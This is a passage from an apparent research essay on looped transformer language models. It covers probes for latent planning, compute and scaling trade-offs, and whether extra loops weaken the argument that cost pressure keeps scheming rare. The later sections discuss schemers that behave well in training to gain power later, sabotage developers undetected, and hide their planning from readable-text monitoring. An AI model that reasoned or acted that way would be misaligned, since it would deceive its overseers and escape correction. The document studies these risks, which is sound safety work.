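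The gains imply that the loops tend to move predictions in a useful direction, and that moving them further would often help. Comparing with the early loops helps most. On a set of science questions, Huginn gained 3.1 points when Liu and colleagues used its first loop for comparison, but only 0.2 when they used its sixteenth. The gains were also larger on close decisions. Four models gained 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where they were least confident, and at most 0.4 on the fifth where they were most confident. This fits the view that loops refine a ranking that is mostly in place after the first pass.

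LoopCD doesn't show how the loops improve the ranking, since successive reasoning steps would also make the last prediction better than the first. Contrasting a strong prediction with a weak one can also help standard language models when a separate, smaller model supplies the weak prediction, so the gain doesn't depend on anything specific to loops. An 11-point gain on AIME also doesn't measure how much reasoning happens inside the loops, because the model writes long solutions, and a slightly better choice at a few uncertain tokens can decide whether the final answer is right.

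The result is also hard to reconcile with a finding about the same model in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking predicts the text of its prompts best after one or two loops. Over six loops, it lost 6.3% of tokens that it had right after the first loop and corrected only 3.9%. This is probably because fine-tuning on written solutions specialised the later loops for writing solutions and made them worse at predicting the text of problems.

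### What would count as planning?

The boot riddle doesn't test planning, because Italy is only a step on the way to the answer and Ouro doesn't have to choose it over another option. To show that a looped language model plans, researchers would need to find at least two options in its hidden state, each with a value that estimates how well it would turn out. They would also need to show that editing an option or its value changes the model's choice. If they found no values, the model might just be using the heuristic of picking whichever option the prompt triggers most strongly. The edits are needed because researchers might otherwise be reading information that the model doesn't use. The Sokoban agents come closest to passing this test, since editing their plans changed their routes, though the evidence that they assign values is weaker.

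The best candidate for a model representing alternatives is Ouro's response to another of Wang and Reid's riddles, which asked for the currency of the boot-shaped country before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Wang and Reid counted how often related concepts appeared in its hidden states. The count for "euro" fell from 259 in the second loop to 188 in the last, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 in the first loop to 390. In Huginn, which wrongly answered "euro", "Italy" hardly appeared. Ouro may have considered the euro and then dropped it, but this is uncertain because Italy is a step towards the lira, not a rival to the euro, and the counts combine many positions in the text. Representing two possible answers is also much less than representing two plans with different consequences.

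The closest evidence for values comes from *Latent Thinking Optimization*, in which Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. On simple maths problems, the classifier almost always ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one, and on programming problems it did so about 80% of the time. Part of this success may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. The classifier also scores a whole attempt, using the states at every token of the answer, so it doesn't show that Huginn has a separate value for each option before it chooses. Du and colleagues used the classifier to select better attempts, but their program compared the attempts outside the model.

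Of these studies, only Wang and Reid's edited a looped language model's reasoning and changed its answers as predicted. Their concept swaps changed a step in the reasoning, not one of several options or its value. The studies therefore show that intermediate concepts affect the answer, but they don't show the combination that planning requires. They are also weak evidence that planning is absent, because the Jacobian lens detects only content that influences the state it targets. It would miss a second plan that a model represented but did not use for the next token.

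## Is extra depth worth what it costs?

Repeating layers improves a language model's predictions, with most of the improvement coming from the second pass. A developer could instead use the same computation for more layers with their own weights, more training text or longer written reasoning, so an extra loop is worthwhile only if it helps more than these would.

### Twenty-two blocks run twice

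Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 blocks twice. A model of this shape would have about 50 million weights per block if it used vectors of 2,048 numbers and a standard block design. The table compares such a model with one that runs the same blocks once and one that has 44 separate blocks.

| | 22 blocks, run once | 22 blocks, run twice | 44 separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the blocks | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion |
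| Memory for those weights | 2.2 GB | 2.2 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Arithmetic operations per token | 2.2 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Blocks in sequence | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Key-value cache for 4,096 tokens | 0.74 GB | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB |

Looping halves the number of weights compared with using 44 separate blocks, but it doesn't reduce computation, because multiplying by a reused weight takes as much work as multiplying by a new one. The user also waits just as long, since the second pass can't start until the first has finished. By default, looping doesn't save cache memory either, because each pass stores its own entries.

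*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on a small 12-layer model. Reading a 4,096-token prompt and writing 64 tokens took 1.00 seconds with one pass and 1.97 seconds with two.

The memory saved by having fewer weights matters less as more conversations share the machine. On a phone with one conversation, the looped model in the table needs 3.7 GB and the 44-block model needs 5.9 GB. On a server with 40 conversations, the caches take 59 GB for either model, so the totals are 61 GB and 63 GB.

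### Why equal parameters flatter a loop

Most early experiments compared looped models with standard models that had the same number of parameters. This is the comparison between the middle and left columns of the table, in which the looped model does twice the arithmetic. If the looped model performs better, the extra computation alone may explain it.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, suggest comparing a looped model with a standard model whose parameter count equals the looped model's parameters multiplied by its number of loops. By this rule, the larger Ouro model should be compared with a standard model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The 112-billion figure is too high for a fair comparison, because Huginn took about as much computation to train as a 32-billion-parameter model.

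Matching computation is harder because looping adds computation, so the developer has to cut some elsewhere. They can make the looped model narrower, give it fewer separate layers or train it on less text, and each choice weakens it in a different way. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in this choice.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. Nearly all of the computation was matched, because every model applied 20 layers to each token and models with more loops simply had fewer separate layers. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

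loss = E + A × (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^−α + B × D^−β

Here N₁ is the number of weights outside the loop, N₂ the number inside it, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. Running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks if φ were 1, and no better than running it once if φ were 0.

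The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A four-loop model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with 1 billion. Applied to the 22 blocks, the formula gives these values:

| Loops | Worth in separate blocks | Cost in separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 44 |
| 4 | 42 | 88 |
| 8 | 57 | 176 |

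This is a rough guide, since Schwethelm and colleagues looped only the middle of their networks. Their models were also small, but they then trained a larger pair with about 20 times the computation of their biggest earlier runs. The four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the other's, within the range of the earlier gaps.

*Truncate or Not?* (2026) fits its own scaling law and also finds that separate layers beat fully trained loops at equal computation.

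The exponent depends on how developers build and train the loop. Backpropagating through only the later loops lowered it to 0.38, but the loss at a given training budget still improved. Skipping part of the backward pass saved about 30% of the computation per token, so the models could train on more text within the same budget. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised the exponent to 0.65. With them, two-loop models matched or beat unlooped ones at some budgets. However, the unlooped models didn't have hyperconnections, which might have helped them too.

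### Comparisons that loops win

*Parcae* (2026) reports that the most efficient way to use a larger training budget is to increase loops and training text together, and that its looped models match standard models up to twice their size. This seems to contradict the previous result, but *Parcae* keeps the number of weights fixed while computation grows with the loops. Its advice therefore suits developers who can't store more weights. Developers who can add layers freely should do that instead, based on Schwethelm and colleagues' evidence.

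Looping also helps when a model is trained on a lot of text for its size. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because a small model takes less computation to run afterwards. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter need less computation to reach a given prediction quality than unlooped models trained on 160. The most efficient ratio for training standard models is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the unlooped models were already gaining little from each extra token.

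*SMELT* (2026) uses mixture-of-experts models to remove the looped model's disadvantage of having fewer weights. Each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add weights without adding much computation. In one comparison, the looped model ran the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. The researchers narrowed its vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 to offset the second pass's computation, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size.

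With all three budgets matched to within about 4%, the looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same loss, and the saving grew with the budget. A smaller test separated the effect of looping from the effect of depth. An unlooped model with 12 layers had a loss of 1.9445, and one with 18 separate layers had a higher loss of 1.9542. Twelve layers looped to an effective depth of 18 reached 1.9257. At a fixed budget, extra depth helped only when it came from repeating layers. *SMELT* doesn't match the number of sequential steps, however, so the looped model may still take longer to answer.

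Gao and colleagues compared a looped model with a standard one that took the same time per training step, rather than one that used the same amount of arithmetic. Their mixture-of-experts model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice in a row. During training, the computer saves only one set of intermediate results for both runs of a layer. This freed enough memory for each device to process two texts at once instead of one, which used the hardware more efficiently. They used the time saved to make the network wider and deeper. After about 600 billion tokens, Loopie overtook the standard model, which has 30 billion parameters.

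Loopie does 1.42 times as much arithmetic as that model, by its creators' own estimate. Its advantage holds for a developer with the same hardware and software, but it could shrink where memory isn't the bottleneck. Running each layer twice in a row also gives up one possible benefit of looping, which is feeding the results of late layers back to early ones.

The Mixture-of-Loops Transformer (MoLT) beat standard models of three sizes after training on the same 400 billion tokens. At 700 million parameters, the U-MoLT version averaged 59.1% on ten tests, compared with 56.6% for the standard model, and reached the standard model's final loss after 233 billion tokens. But a second loop doubled the training computation in the small-model tests. If the same holds at this size, training U-MoLT on 233 billion tokens takes as much computation as training the standard model on 466 billion, or 16%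 more than the standard model's full run. A run planned to end at 233 billion tokens would probably do better than a longer run stopped there, so the two models may need about the same amount of training computation.

| Study | What it holds equal | How the looped model still differs | Loops do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Computation and effective depth | Fewer weights | Worse |
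| *Parcae* | Weights and training text | More computation | Better |
| *How to Loop Your Transformer* | Prediction quality, in heavily trained models | Less text per parameter | Better |
| *SMELT* | Computation per token, weights and cache | More layers in sequence | Better |
| Gao and colleagues | Training time and text | More arithmetic, fewer weights | Better |
| *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* | Training text and, nearly, weights | About twice the training computation | Better |

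Loops also compete with better ways of training separate layers. Vegesna and Dahal add layers partway through training and feed earlier results back in at intervals. They report that a standard model needs 1.6 times as much computation to match theirs at a budget of 10²⁰ operations. They project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶ operations, but this is a very long extrapolation. *SMELT*'s largest measured saving, 18%, corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, though the two studies used different baselines.

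### Reasoning and memorised facts

Looped models may reason better than their average loss suggests. Saunshi and colleagues reported in 2025 that looped language models had a higher loss than standard models given the same computation, and did worse on questions that test memorised knowledge, but matched or beat them on reasoning. A plausible reason is that repeating layers adds no facts to the weights but lets the model repeat a useful reasoning step.

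*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much longer training run. It compared a looped model trained on about 3 trillion tokens with a standard model about twice its size trained on about 6 trillion. Both used the same total training computation. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the larger one on the reasoning tests GSM8K and BBH, but it trailed on the overall average and used more computation for each answer.

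Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't confirm the advantage in reasoning, because their models showed no consistent differences on maths word problems or simple reasoning tasks beyond the variation between runs. The models may have been too small to show a difference, or their training text may have contained too little reasoning.

*SMELT* gives the looped model as many weights as the baseline. Looping then helped on every kind of text, but it saved more training computation on code (20.4%) than on mathematics and science (16.6%) or general knowledge (14.9%). In the largest models, benchmark scores rose by more than the lower loss predicted, by an extra 1.9 points for symbolic problem solving and 0.1 for world knowledge. In the smallest, the extra gains were 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively.

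Looped models therefore seem weaker on knowledge because they have fewer weights, and developers can avoid this by adding experts. Their advantage in reasoning is less certain and may depend on model size. Loopie's gains weren't specific to reasoning either. The eight tests that Gao and colleagues averaged mostly cover knowledge, common sense and reading, and don't include a separate maths test.

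### The case for stopping at two

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 18 trillion tokens each. The versions ran one, two, three and four loops respectively, in both training and use. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten tests |
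|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 27.4% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 28.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 24.5% | 34.3% |

Part of the sharp drop after two loops may come from an unusual design. The model runs its loops in parallel to avoid the delay of a second pass. The result of a position's first loop isn't available when its second loop starts, so the second loop uses the previous position's result together with the position's own token embedding. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same damage at every loop while the benefit of each loop shrinks, so the damage soon outweighs the benefit.

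That may be right, but their evidence for the balance is weak. They measured the benefit as a change in the output probabilities and the damage as a distance between hidden states, so comparing the two numbers means little. The explanation also doesn't show why three loops do so much worse than one on SWE-bench.

Designs without this mismatch provide better evidence for two loops. In *SMELT*'s test at fixed budgets, the loss was 1.9257 with two loops, 1.9385 with three and 1.9360 with four. Three and four loops did worse because each extra loop forced the model to be narrower. Gao and colleagues also got the best return from the second loop, and Nanbeige4.2's developers stopped at two for similar reasons.

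These results are about how best to use a fixed amount of training compute, and more loops can be better under other constraints. In *Parcae*, the best loop count rises with training compute when the number of weights stays fixed. But Schwethelm and colleagues note that Parcae's gains from more loops at test time level off at about the average number used in training, much as Huginn's did. So a language model would probably have to train with about fifty loops to benefit from fifty at test time.

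### Loops only where they help

A model with a fixed loop count runs every token through the same number of passes, though many tokens don't need that much depth. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design by Bae and colleagues, trains a small router that sets how many passes each token gets, and the design limits how many tokens can continue to another pass.

You et al. train the model to make a similar decision, using the measured benefit of another loop. When a token stops during training, they run one more loop without backpropagation and check whether the prediction improves. They then teach the model to continue only for the tokens with the largest gains, which together account for 99% of the total improvement. The table compares versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on ten tests of maths, programming, science and tool use.

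| Model | Computation per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 37.7% |
| Ouro-style, two loops | 1.91 | 37.3% |
| You and colleagues' design, always two loops | 1.99 | 39.4% |
| The same design, up to two loops | 1.21 | 40.6% |
| The same design, up to eight loops | 2.37 | 42.5% |

Always running two loops raised the score by 1.7 points, so more than half of the gain at two loops came from design changes other than choosing which tokens to loop. Choosing the tokens added another 1.2 points and removed most of the extra computation, but it saved less of the extra time. With a limit of two loops, the model did 22% more arithmetic per token than the standard model and took 30% to 34% longer to answer.

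You et al. also compared loops with longer written reasoning. They capped the number of tokens each model could write on competition maths problems and plotted its score against the total computation it used. Ouro-style and Huginn-style models gained more than the standard model from each doubling of computation, but scored lower at every budget where they could be compared. At those budgets, letting a standard model write more would have worked better.

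The adaptive model reversed this result. With the same computation, it reached 15.4%, while the standard model levelled off at 12.0%. This is direct evidence that loops can be a better use of computation than writing more text once extra text stops helping. But the evidence comes from small models trained on another model's written solutions, and the adaptive model took more computation to train.

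In LoopCoder-v2, written reasoning had a much larger effect than looping. The second loop raised the LiveCodeBench score by 8 points, and training the two-loop model to reason in writing raised it by another 27. Yang, Guo and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal computation, and long written answers use a lot of it, but the result suggests that loops are more useful as an addition to written reasoning than as a replacement for it.

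### Cheaper memory and shorter waits

Looped models don't need a separate cache for every pass. LoopCoder-v2 stores the full cache from its first loop. Later loops read that cache along with their own entries for the most recent 64 tokens. Yang, Guo and colleagues also describe MELT, which keeps one cache per layer and updates it at each loop. In the 22-block example, a single cache would take about 0.74 GB instead of 1.5 GB, the same as for one pass.

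MoLT's faster versions also remove most of the waiting time. Each loop starts again from the token embeddings and uses attention to read the previous loop's results, but only at earlier positions. When the model writes a new token, those results are already in the cache, so it runs its layers only once. U-MoLT, which loops only the first half of its layers, read the 4,096-token prompt and wrote 64 tokens in 0.997 seconds, about the same time as the standard model. In a separate test, this shortcut hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

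These timings come from models with about 113 million parameters on a single GPU. During generation, the model now builds depth from one position to the next, like the models that carry a hidden state forward, instead of running each token through two passes.

### Two loops or fifty?

For general language models, it is currently worth running two loops, or a few more for selected tokens. Running the 22 blocks fifty times would take 1,100 block applications per token and, without a shared cache, 37 GB of cache for a single 4,096-token conversation. By Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, those fifty loops would be equivalent to about 133 separate blocks. Fifty is far outside the range they tested, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of eight for the loops to match separate blocks using the same compute.

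Two loops are easiest to justify in mixture-of-experts models, where extra experts can replace the lost weights, and on devices with little memory and one user. On those devices, four or more loops may also make sense if the user can wait, because a larger model wouldn't fit in memory.

Fifty or more loops can be worthwhile in small networks built for puzzles. In a two-layer network with 7 million weights, 2,688 layer applications take about as much arithmetic per Sudoku cell as a 9-billion-parameter model uses per token.

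Using more loops could make more sense for language models if good training text runs short. A developer with spare computation but no new text can train a larger model or repeat the old text, but the gains from both diminish. The results from heavily trained models suggest that looping could then be a better use of the computation, although nobody has shown this for fifty loops.

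## Do looped models weaken the argument that cost pressure keeps planning rare?

The compute needed for extra loops matters to AI alignment as well as to budgets. If planning takes many steps and each step takes a lot of compute, training may produce networks that rely on heuristics, which are less likely to pursue an unintended aim competently. Looping weakens this argument, mostly by allowing more steps for planning. But planning still has to improve performance on the task for training to favor it.

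### Where the argument comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Producing a good result isn't enough to qualify, because the search may have been done by the system's designer, as with a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle.

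The search for a good action can happen in two places. Training can do it in advance and build finely tuned heuristics into the weights, or the trained network can do it when it meets a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. They measure optimization by how many times a process halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training has P units of optimization to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It spends f(x) units on building a network that can do x units of searching for itself, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

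(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that adding one unit of search takes 50 units of training away from tuning heuristics. With 10 situations, each loses 5 units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search, so the training is better used on heuristics. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.05 units of tuning for the same gain, so search is the better use. Varied tasks therefore favour search. But the amount of search, x, is limited because the trained network can do only so much computation when it runs.

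Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour search too, because a general method for getting through any maze takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour search, since it rewards working out heuristics in advance. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

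In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith makes a similar argument about a narrower worry. A schemer is a model that does well in training so that it can gain power later. It has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and check whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Other models can skip this reasoning. Carlsmith's best guess is that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from a simpler goal. The models Carlsmith compares with schemers may plan as well, so this isn't an argument against planning in general.

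The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Planning needs many serial steps.
2. The architecture or the training process limits those steps or charges for them.
3. Heuristics do nearly as well with fewer steps.
4. Training therefore selects heuristics over planning.

Neither work applies this argument to looped transformers, so judging how well the premises hold there is a matter of inference.

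### How many steps does planning take?

Looping doesn't change how many steps a problem requires, but it makes that number easier to measure. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer to play Sokoban, the box-pushing game used in the earlier planning studies. The model runs one block of layers up to 16 times before each move and stops when its predicted move has almost stopped changing. In levels it solved, it averaged about 6 loops with one push remaining and more than 10 with 19 remaining. Versions trained with a fixed 4 or 8 loops did substantially worse than one with 16.

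Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to read the best solution from the hidden state after different numbers of loops. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth. For the sixteenth push, it rose only from 27% to 30%, though both figures were above the 16% for a probe given just the board. The agent seems to use its loops mostly to work out the next few moves, with only a rough plan for the rest. Rusch and colleagues didn't edit these plans to see whether the agent relied on them, or look for alternatives it had rejected. The evidence for planning is therefore weaker than for the convolutional Sokoban agents, but it comes from a looped transformer.

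Long plans do seem to need more steps, but short ones may fit inside a standard language model. Saparov and colleagues' small transformers could search about a dozen steps ahead in a few layers by merging paths in parallel. A model with 100 layers has room for some search of this kind, so the standard architecture never ruled out planning altogether. The fixed number of layers matters most for long plans in which each step depends on the result of the last.

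### A limit that developers can move

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, but developers can increase a looped model's loop count during training and, less reliably, afterwards. This raises the upper limit on x in Hubinger and colleagues' model. They anticipated something like this in 2019, when they listed recurrent networks among the architectures more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. A network that must finish computing when it produces its output is under an implicit time penalty, which is smaller for a network that can save intermediate results and continue.

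Looping also lets a network become deeper without becoming larger. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists three things that a developer could penalize to discourage slow reasoning: the network's size, its average amount of computation and its depth as a circuit. Adding layers to a standard transformer increases all three. Running a block four times instead of once quadruples its computation and depth but adds no weights, so pressure to keep a network small no longer keeps it shallow.

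Carlsmith roughly estimates how much of a model's computation scheming would use, assuming a network with 1,000 layers and at most about 10,000 serial steps. If deciding to behave well for strategic reasons takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go towards earning reward. Carlsmith also assumes that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, takes up at most 0.0001% of the weights in a trillion-parameter model. The share of computation used by the extra reasoning is therefore a thousand times the share of weights used by the more complicated goal.

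Carlsmith notes that it's unclear how this calculation applies to models with more recurrence. If the same network runs four times, it has 40,000 steps, and the ten steps take up 0.025% of them. With 50 loops, the share falls to 0.002%, which is still 20 times the complicated goal's share. The two shares would match at 1,000 loops. If the developer uses looping to save weights and keeps the same total depth, the share doesn't fall. On these assumptions, a few loops reduce scheming's share without reversing Carlsmith's comparison.

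### When are the extra steps free?

The looped language models that companies released in 2026 run a fixed number of loops, so their training loss has no penalty for using more steps. Once the developer has chosen the loop count, a procedure that needs every loop uses the same amount of computation as one that reaches its answer early and leaves it unchanged for the remaining loops.

Planning can still lower the reward, because the steps it uses might have done something else. This is one of two ways Carlsmith says extra reasoning could count against a model; the other is that training might favour fast procedures for their own sake. In current looped language models, the loss in reward may be small. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) compared small models trained to run a fixed three or eight loops. The three-loop model was only about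 0.02 bits per byte worse at predicting text. The last five loops therefore added little on average, and a network could probably use some of them for planning without losing much.

A training process can also charge for each loop, as Graves's ponder cost did. That makes the price explicit, and a made-up example shows how it affects the choice between a heuristic and a search. Suppose that a heuristic reaches a loss of 0.50 on some token after 4 loops, while a search reaches 0.20 after 16. If each loop adds c to the loss, the totals are

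heuristic: 0.50 + 4c

search: 0.20 + 16c

The search does better if its 12 extra loops cost less than the 0.30 it saves, which means that c must be below 0.025.

Now suppose that only 1% of tokens need the search and that the heuristic does as well as the search on the rest. If each token can stop separately, the threshold stays the same, because the other 99% still stop after 4 loops. If all tokens must run for the same number of loops, they all run 12 extra loops, but the average loss falls by only 1% of 0.30, or 0.003. The search is then worthwhile only if c is below 0.00025.

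A server that handles many conversations at once falls between these cases, because a batch has to keep running until the token that needs the most loops has finished, as Wu and colleagues point out. In a batch of 32 tokens, there is about a 28% chance that at least one needs the search, so each token runs 3.3 extra loops on average. That puts the threshold at about 0.0009.

| Tokens that need the search | How tokens stop | Search pays if a loop costs less than |
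|---|---|---|
| All | Separately or together | 0.025 |
| 1% | Separately | 0.025 |
| 1% | In batches of 32 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | All at the same depth | 0.00025 |

Batching reduces the savings from stopping early. Tokens in Wu and colleagues' best models stopped after about three loops on average, but batches of 32 ran for 4.4 to 4.7. In the larger Ouro model, individual tokens could skip about a tenth of their loops with no loss of quality, while a batch of 32 could skip only about 1%. Unless the developer adds a penalty for this waiting to the loss, it affects how many loops the developer is willing to allow but not which procedure the weights encode.

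Rusch and colleagues prove that letting easy cases stop early can greatly reduce average computation. They construct a family of decision problems in which most situations are easy and a few are hard. For situations described by n + 1 bits, a policy that can stop early needs at most kn + 1 steps on average, where k is a constant. For large enough n, every optimal policy with a fixed running time needs more than n² steps. If k is 10 and n is 1,000, that is at most about 10,000 steps on average compared with more than a million. The theorem limits the length of each policy's program, which rules out storing a table of answers. It shows that adaptive stopping can make difficult reasoning practical when it is rarely needed, but not that training will discover such reasoning.

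### Prices that don't restrain computation

A penalty in the loss function may barely limit how many steps a network takes. Wu and colleagues trained looped models to predict when each token should stop, up to a maximum of eight loops. In one version, the training loss scored a weighted mixture of the states from all eight loops and added a penalty that favoured early stopping. The models predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average, but under the usual stopping rule the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops. Graves's networks had also learned to keep running while being penalised for only a few steps.

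Scoring the prediction from each loop separately fixed this only when the penalty was strong. With a weak penalty, tokens still ran for more than six loops, even though they stopped once their accumulated probability of stopping reached 5%. A penalty ten times as strong, with a less extreme stopping rule, brought the average down to about three loops. So a small penalty on computation may not discourage long procedures much.

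Ouro's exit gate penalizes each extra loop by about 0.005 of loss. Its developers added this penalty only after freezing the rest of the model, so it can cut a procedure short but can't have influenced which procedure the weights contain.

The timing of the benefit also matters. If the search in the example lowered the loss by 0.025 at every loop from the fifth to the sixteenth, a gate like Ouro's would let it continue. If the search produced nothing useful until the end, the gate would learn to stop at the fifth loop because that loop would bring no improvement. Ouro's main loss averages the predictions after all four loops, and Huginn's random loop counts require usable predictions at many depths. Both training methods therefore also favour gradual refinement over a search that answers only at the end. This is an inference from how these models are trained, and an experiment could test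 it by scoring only the final loop.

### An agent that pays for time to think

The convolutional Sokoban agents show what a trained network does when it loses points for taking time to think. Taufeeque and colleagues observed the agent circling, which loses it 0.1 points per step, while finishing a level earns 10. The agent tends to circle when its plan is poor. The plan's F1 score, which counts both missing and mistaken moves, was 51% when the agent began to circle, compared with 68% at similar points in other levels.

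In the versions of the agent that could stand still instead of circling, the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. A lower penalty made the agent stand still more often but hardly changed the total time it spent standing or circling. Halving the penalty therefore didn't lead the agent to spend more time planning. Over this range, the puzzles seem to have affected planning time more than the size of the penalty did, although the agent still incurred some penalty for every step.

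This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which any penalty for taking time leads training to select heuristics. The agent learned to plan despite the penalty because a careless push could lose it the whole level, so the size of the benefit from planning matters as much as the penalty on steps.

### When heuristics are good enough

Heuristics work better on some tasks than on others. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch and colleagues compared their agent with a network that ran the same block only once, in Sokoban and in simulated robot tasks. When a robot arm had to press buttons to produce a colour pattern, the single-pass network succeeded 89.9% of the time and the looped agent 91.4%. When the arm had to rearrange two cubes, the success rates were 15.2% and 67.7%. In Sokoban, the single-pass network learned almost nothing. These results show that a shallow procedure can nearly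 match a looped one on one task and fail on another, though they don't prove that the looped network searches.

More training can also make thinking less valuable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of extra thinking appeared within 70 million training steps. On hard levels, it then grew a little and levelled off after about 200 million steps, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They speculate that the agent had learned better heuristics for when to think. These results fit the argument's third premise only for puzzles easy enough that experience can replace some of the thinking.

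Good heuristics are probably enough for a language model to predict much of ordinary text, but they may not be enough to predict the next line of a difficult proof. Hubinger and colleagues add that training on human text could also favour planning because people plan. A network that predicts people well may have to represent how planning works, and could then use the same mechanism to do its own planning.

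### Does reusing a block favour search?

Sharing weights may also give search an advantage over heuristics, because a looped transformer can learn a repeated step once instead of in every layer. A looped model also has fewer weights than an unlooped one of the same depth and width, so it has less capacity to store many separate heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the constraints that favour simplicity, which they expect to favour mesa-optimizers. Gao and colleagues, based on earlier research on looped models, describe looping as a bias towards reusable update rules and iterative algorithms.

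The Sokoban results from *Looped Actor* support this. The looped agent solved about twice as many levels as a network that Rusch and colleagues trained with 16 separate blocks, which matched the looped agent's maximum depth and had 16 times as many weights. On 20 robot tasks, the two did about equally well: the looped agent averaged 69.7% and the larger network 68.5%. Reusing weights seems to help most when the task requires planning, though difficulties in training the larger network could explain part of the gap on Sokoban.

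Looped transformers can also provably learn a form of optimization. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Gatmiry and colleagues about linear regression, in which a model has to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. A trained looped transformer does this by gradient descent, taking one step per loop to adjust a candidate rule and reduce its error on the examples. This is search in a broad sense, because the model looks for a rule that scores well on an internal objective. But it isn't planning, because the model doesn't choose among actions or predict their consequences.

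Other evidence supports the cost-pressure argument. *ALTA* (2024) compares trained transformers with shared weights to two hand-written programs that solve the same problem. One goes through the input in sequence and needs 7 rules. The other adds up the input and takes a remainder, which needs 31 rules but fewer layers. The trained models behaved more like the second program. Even with shared weights, training appeared to favour the shallower procedure over the one with the shorter description, as the argument predicts. However, the number of rules may be a poor measure of what is simple for a neural network.

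*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) attributes the advantage of looped networks to how looping changes the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the weights. On that account, looping affects which solutions training can easily reach, whether or not they have short descriptions, so the advantage may not come from simplicity.

Even if looping favours short, repeated procedures, many of these aren't searches, such as following a chain of pointers. Looping should therefore favour search only where a task rewards comparing options and the network can compare them by repeating a simple step.

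### Language models could already plan in writing

The most obvious objection is that written reasoning had already given models plenty of depth, since a model can list several plans in its text and compare them. If the argument's conclusion was that language models would rarely plan at all, written reasoning had weakened it before any company released a large looped model.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the extra reasoning time that scheming takes probably doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that in an experiment, a model that started with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning would keep the habit through a similar amount of training, even with a mild penalty on length.

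The same post notes that these models' written reasoning contains no signs of scheming in ordinary training environments. Commenters disputed how much this shows, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how it would be rewarded. The post attributes the absence mainly to human text, which supplies most of what a model knows and keeps its written steps close to those a person might take. Human writing contains no direct examples of hidden vectors, so this protection may be weaker inside a loop. The post also suggests that the more dangerous kinds of scheming need more serial steps than a current forward pass contains. Looping therefore affects whether models have to write their plans down more than whether they can plan. Carlsmith had suggested forcing models to plan in readable text as one way to put pressure on schemers, and extra loops make that harder to enforce.

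### Room to plan is not a reason to plan

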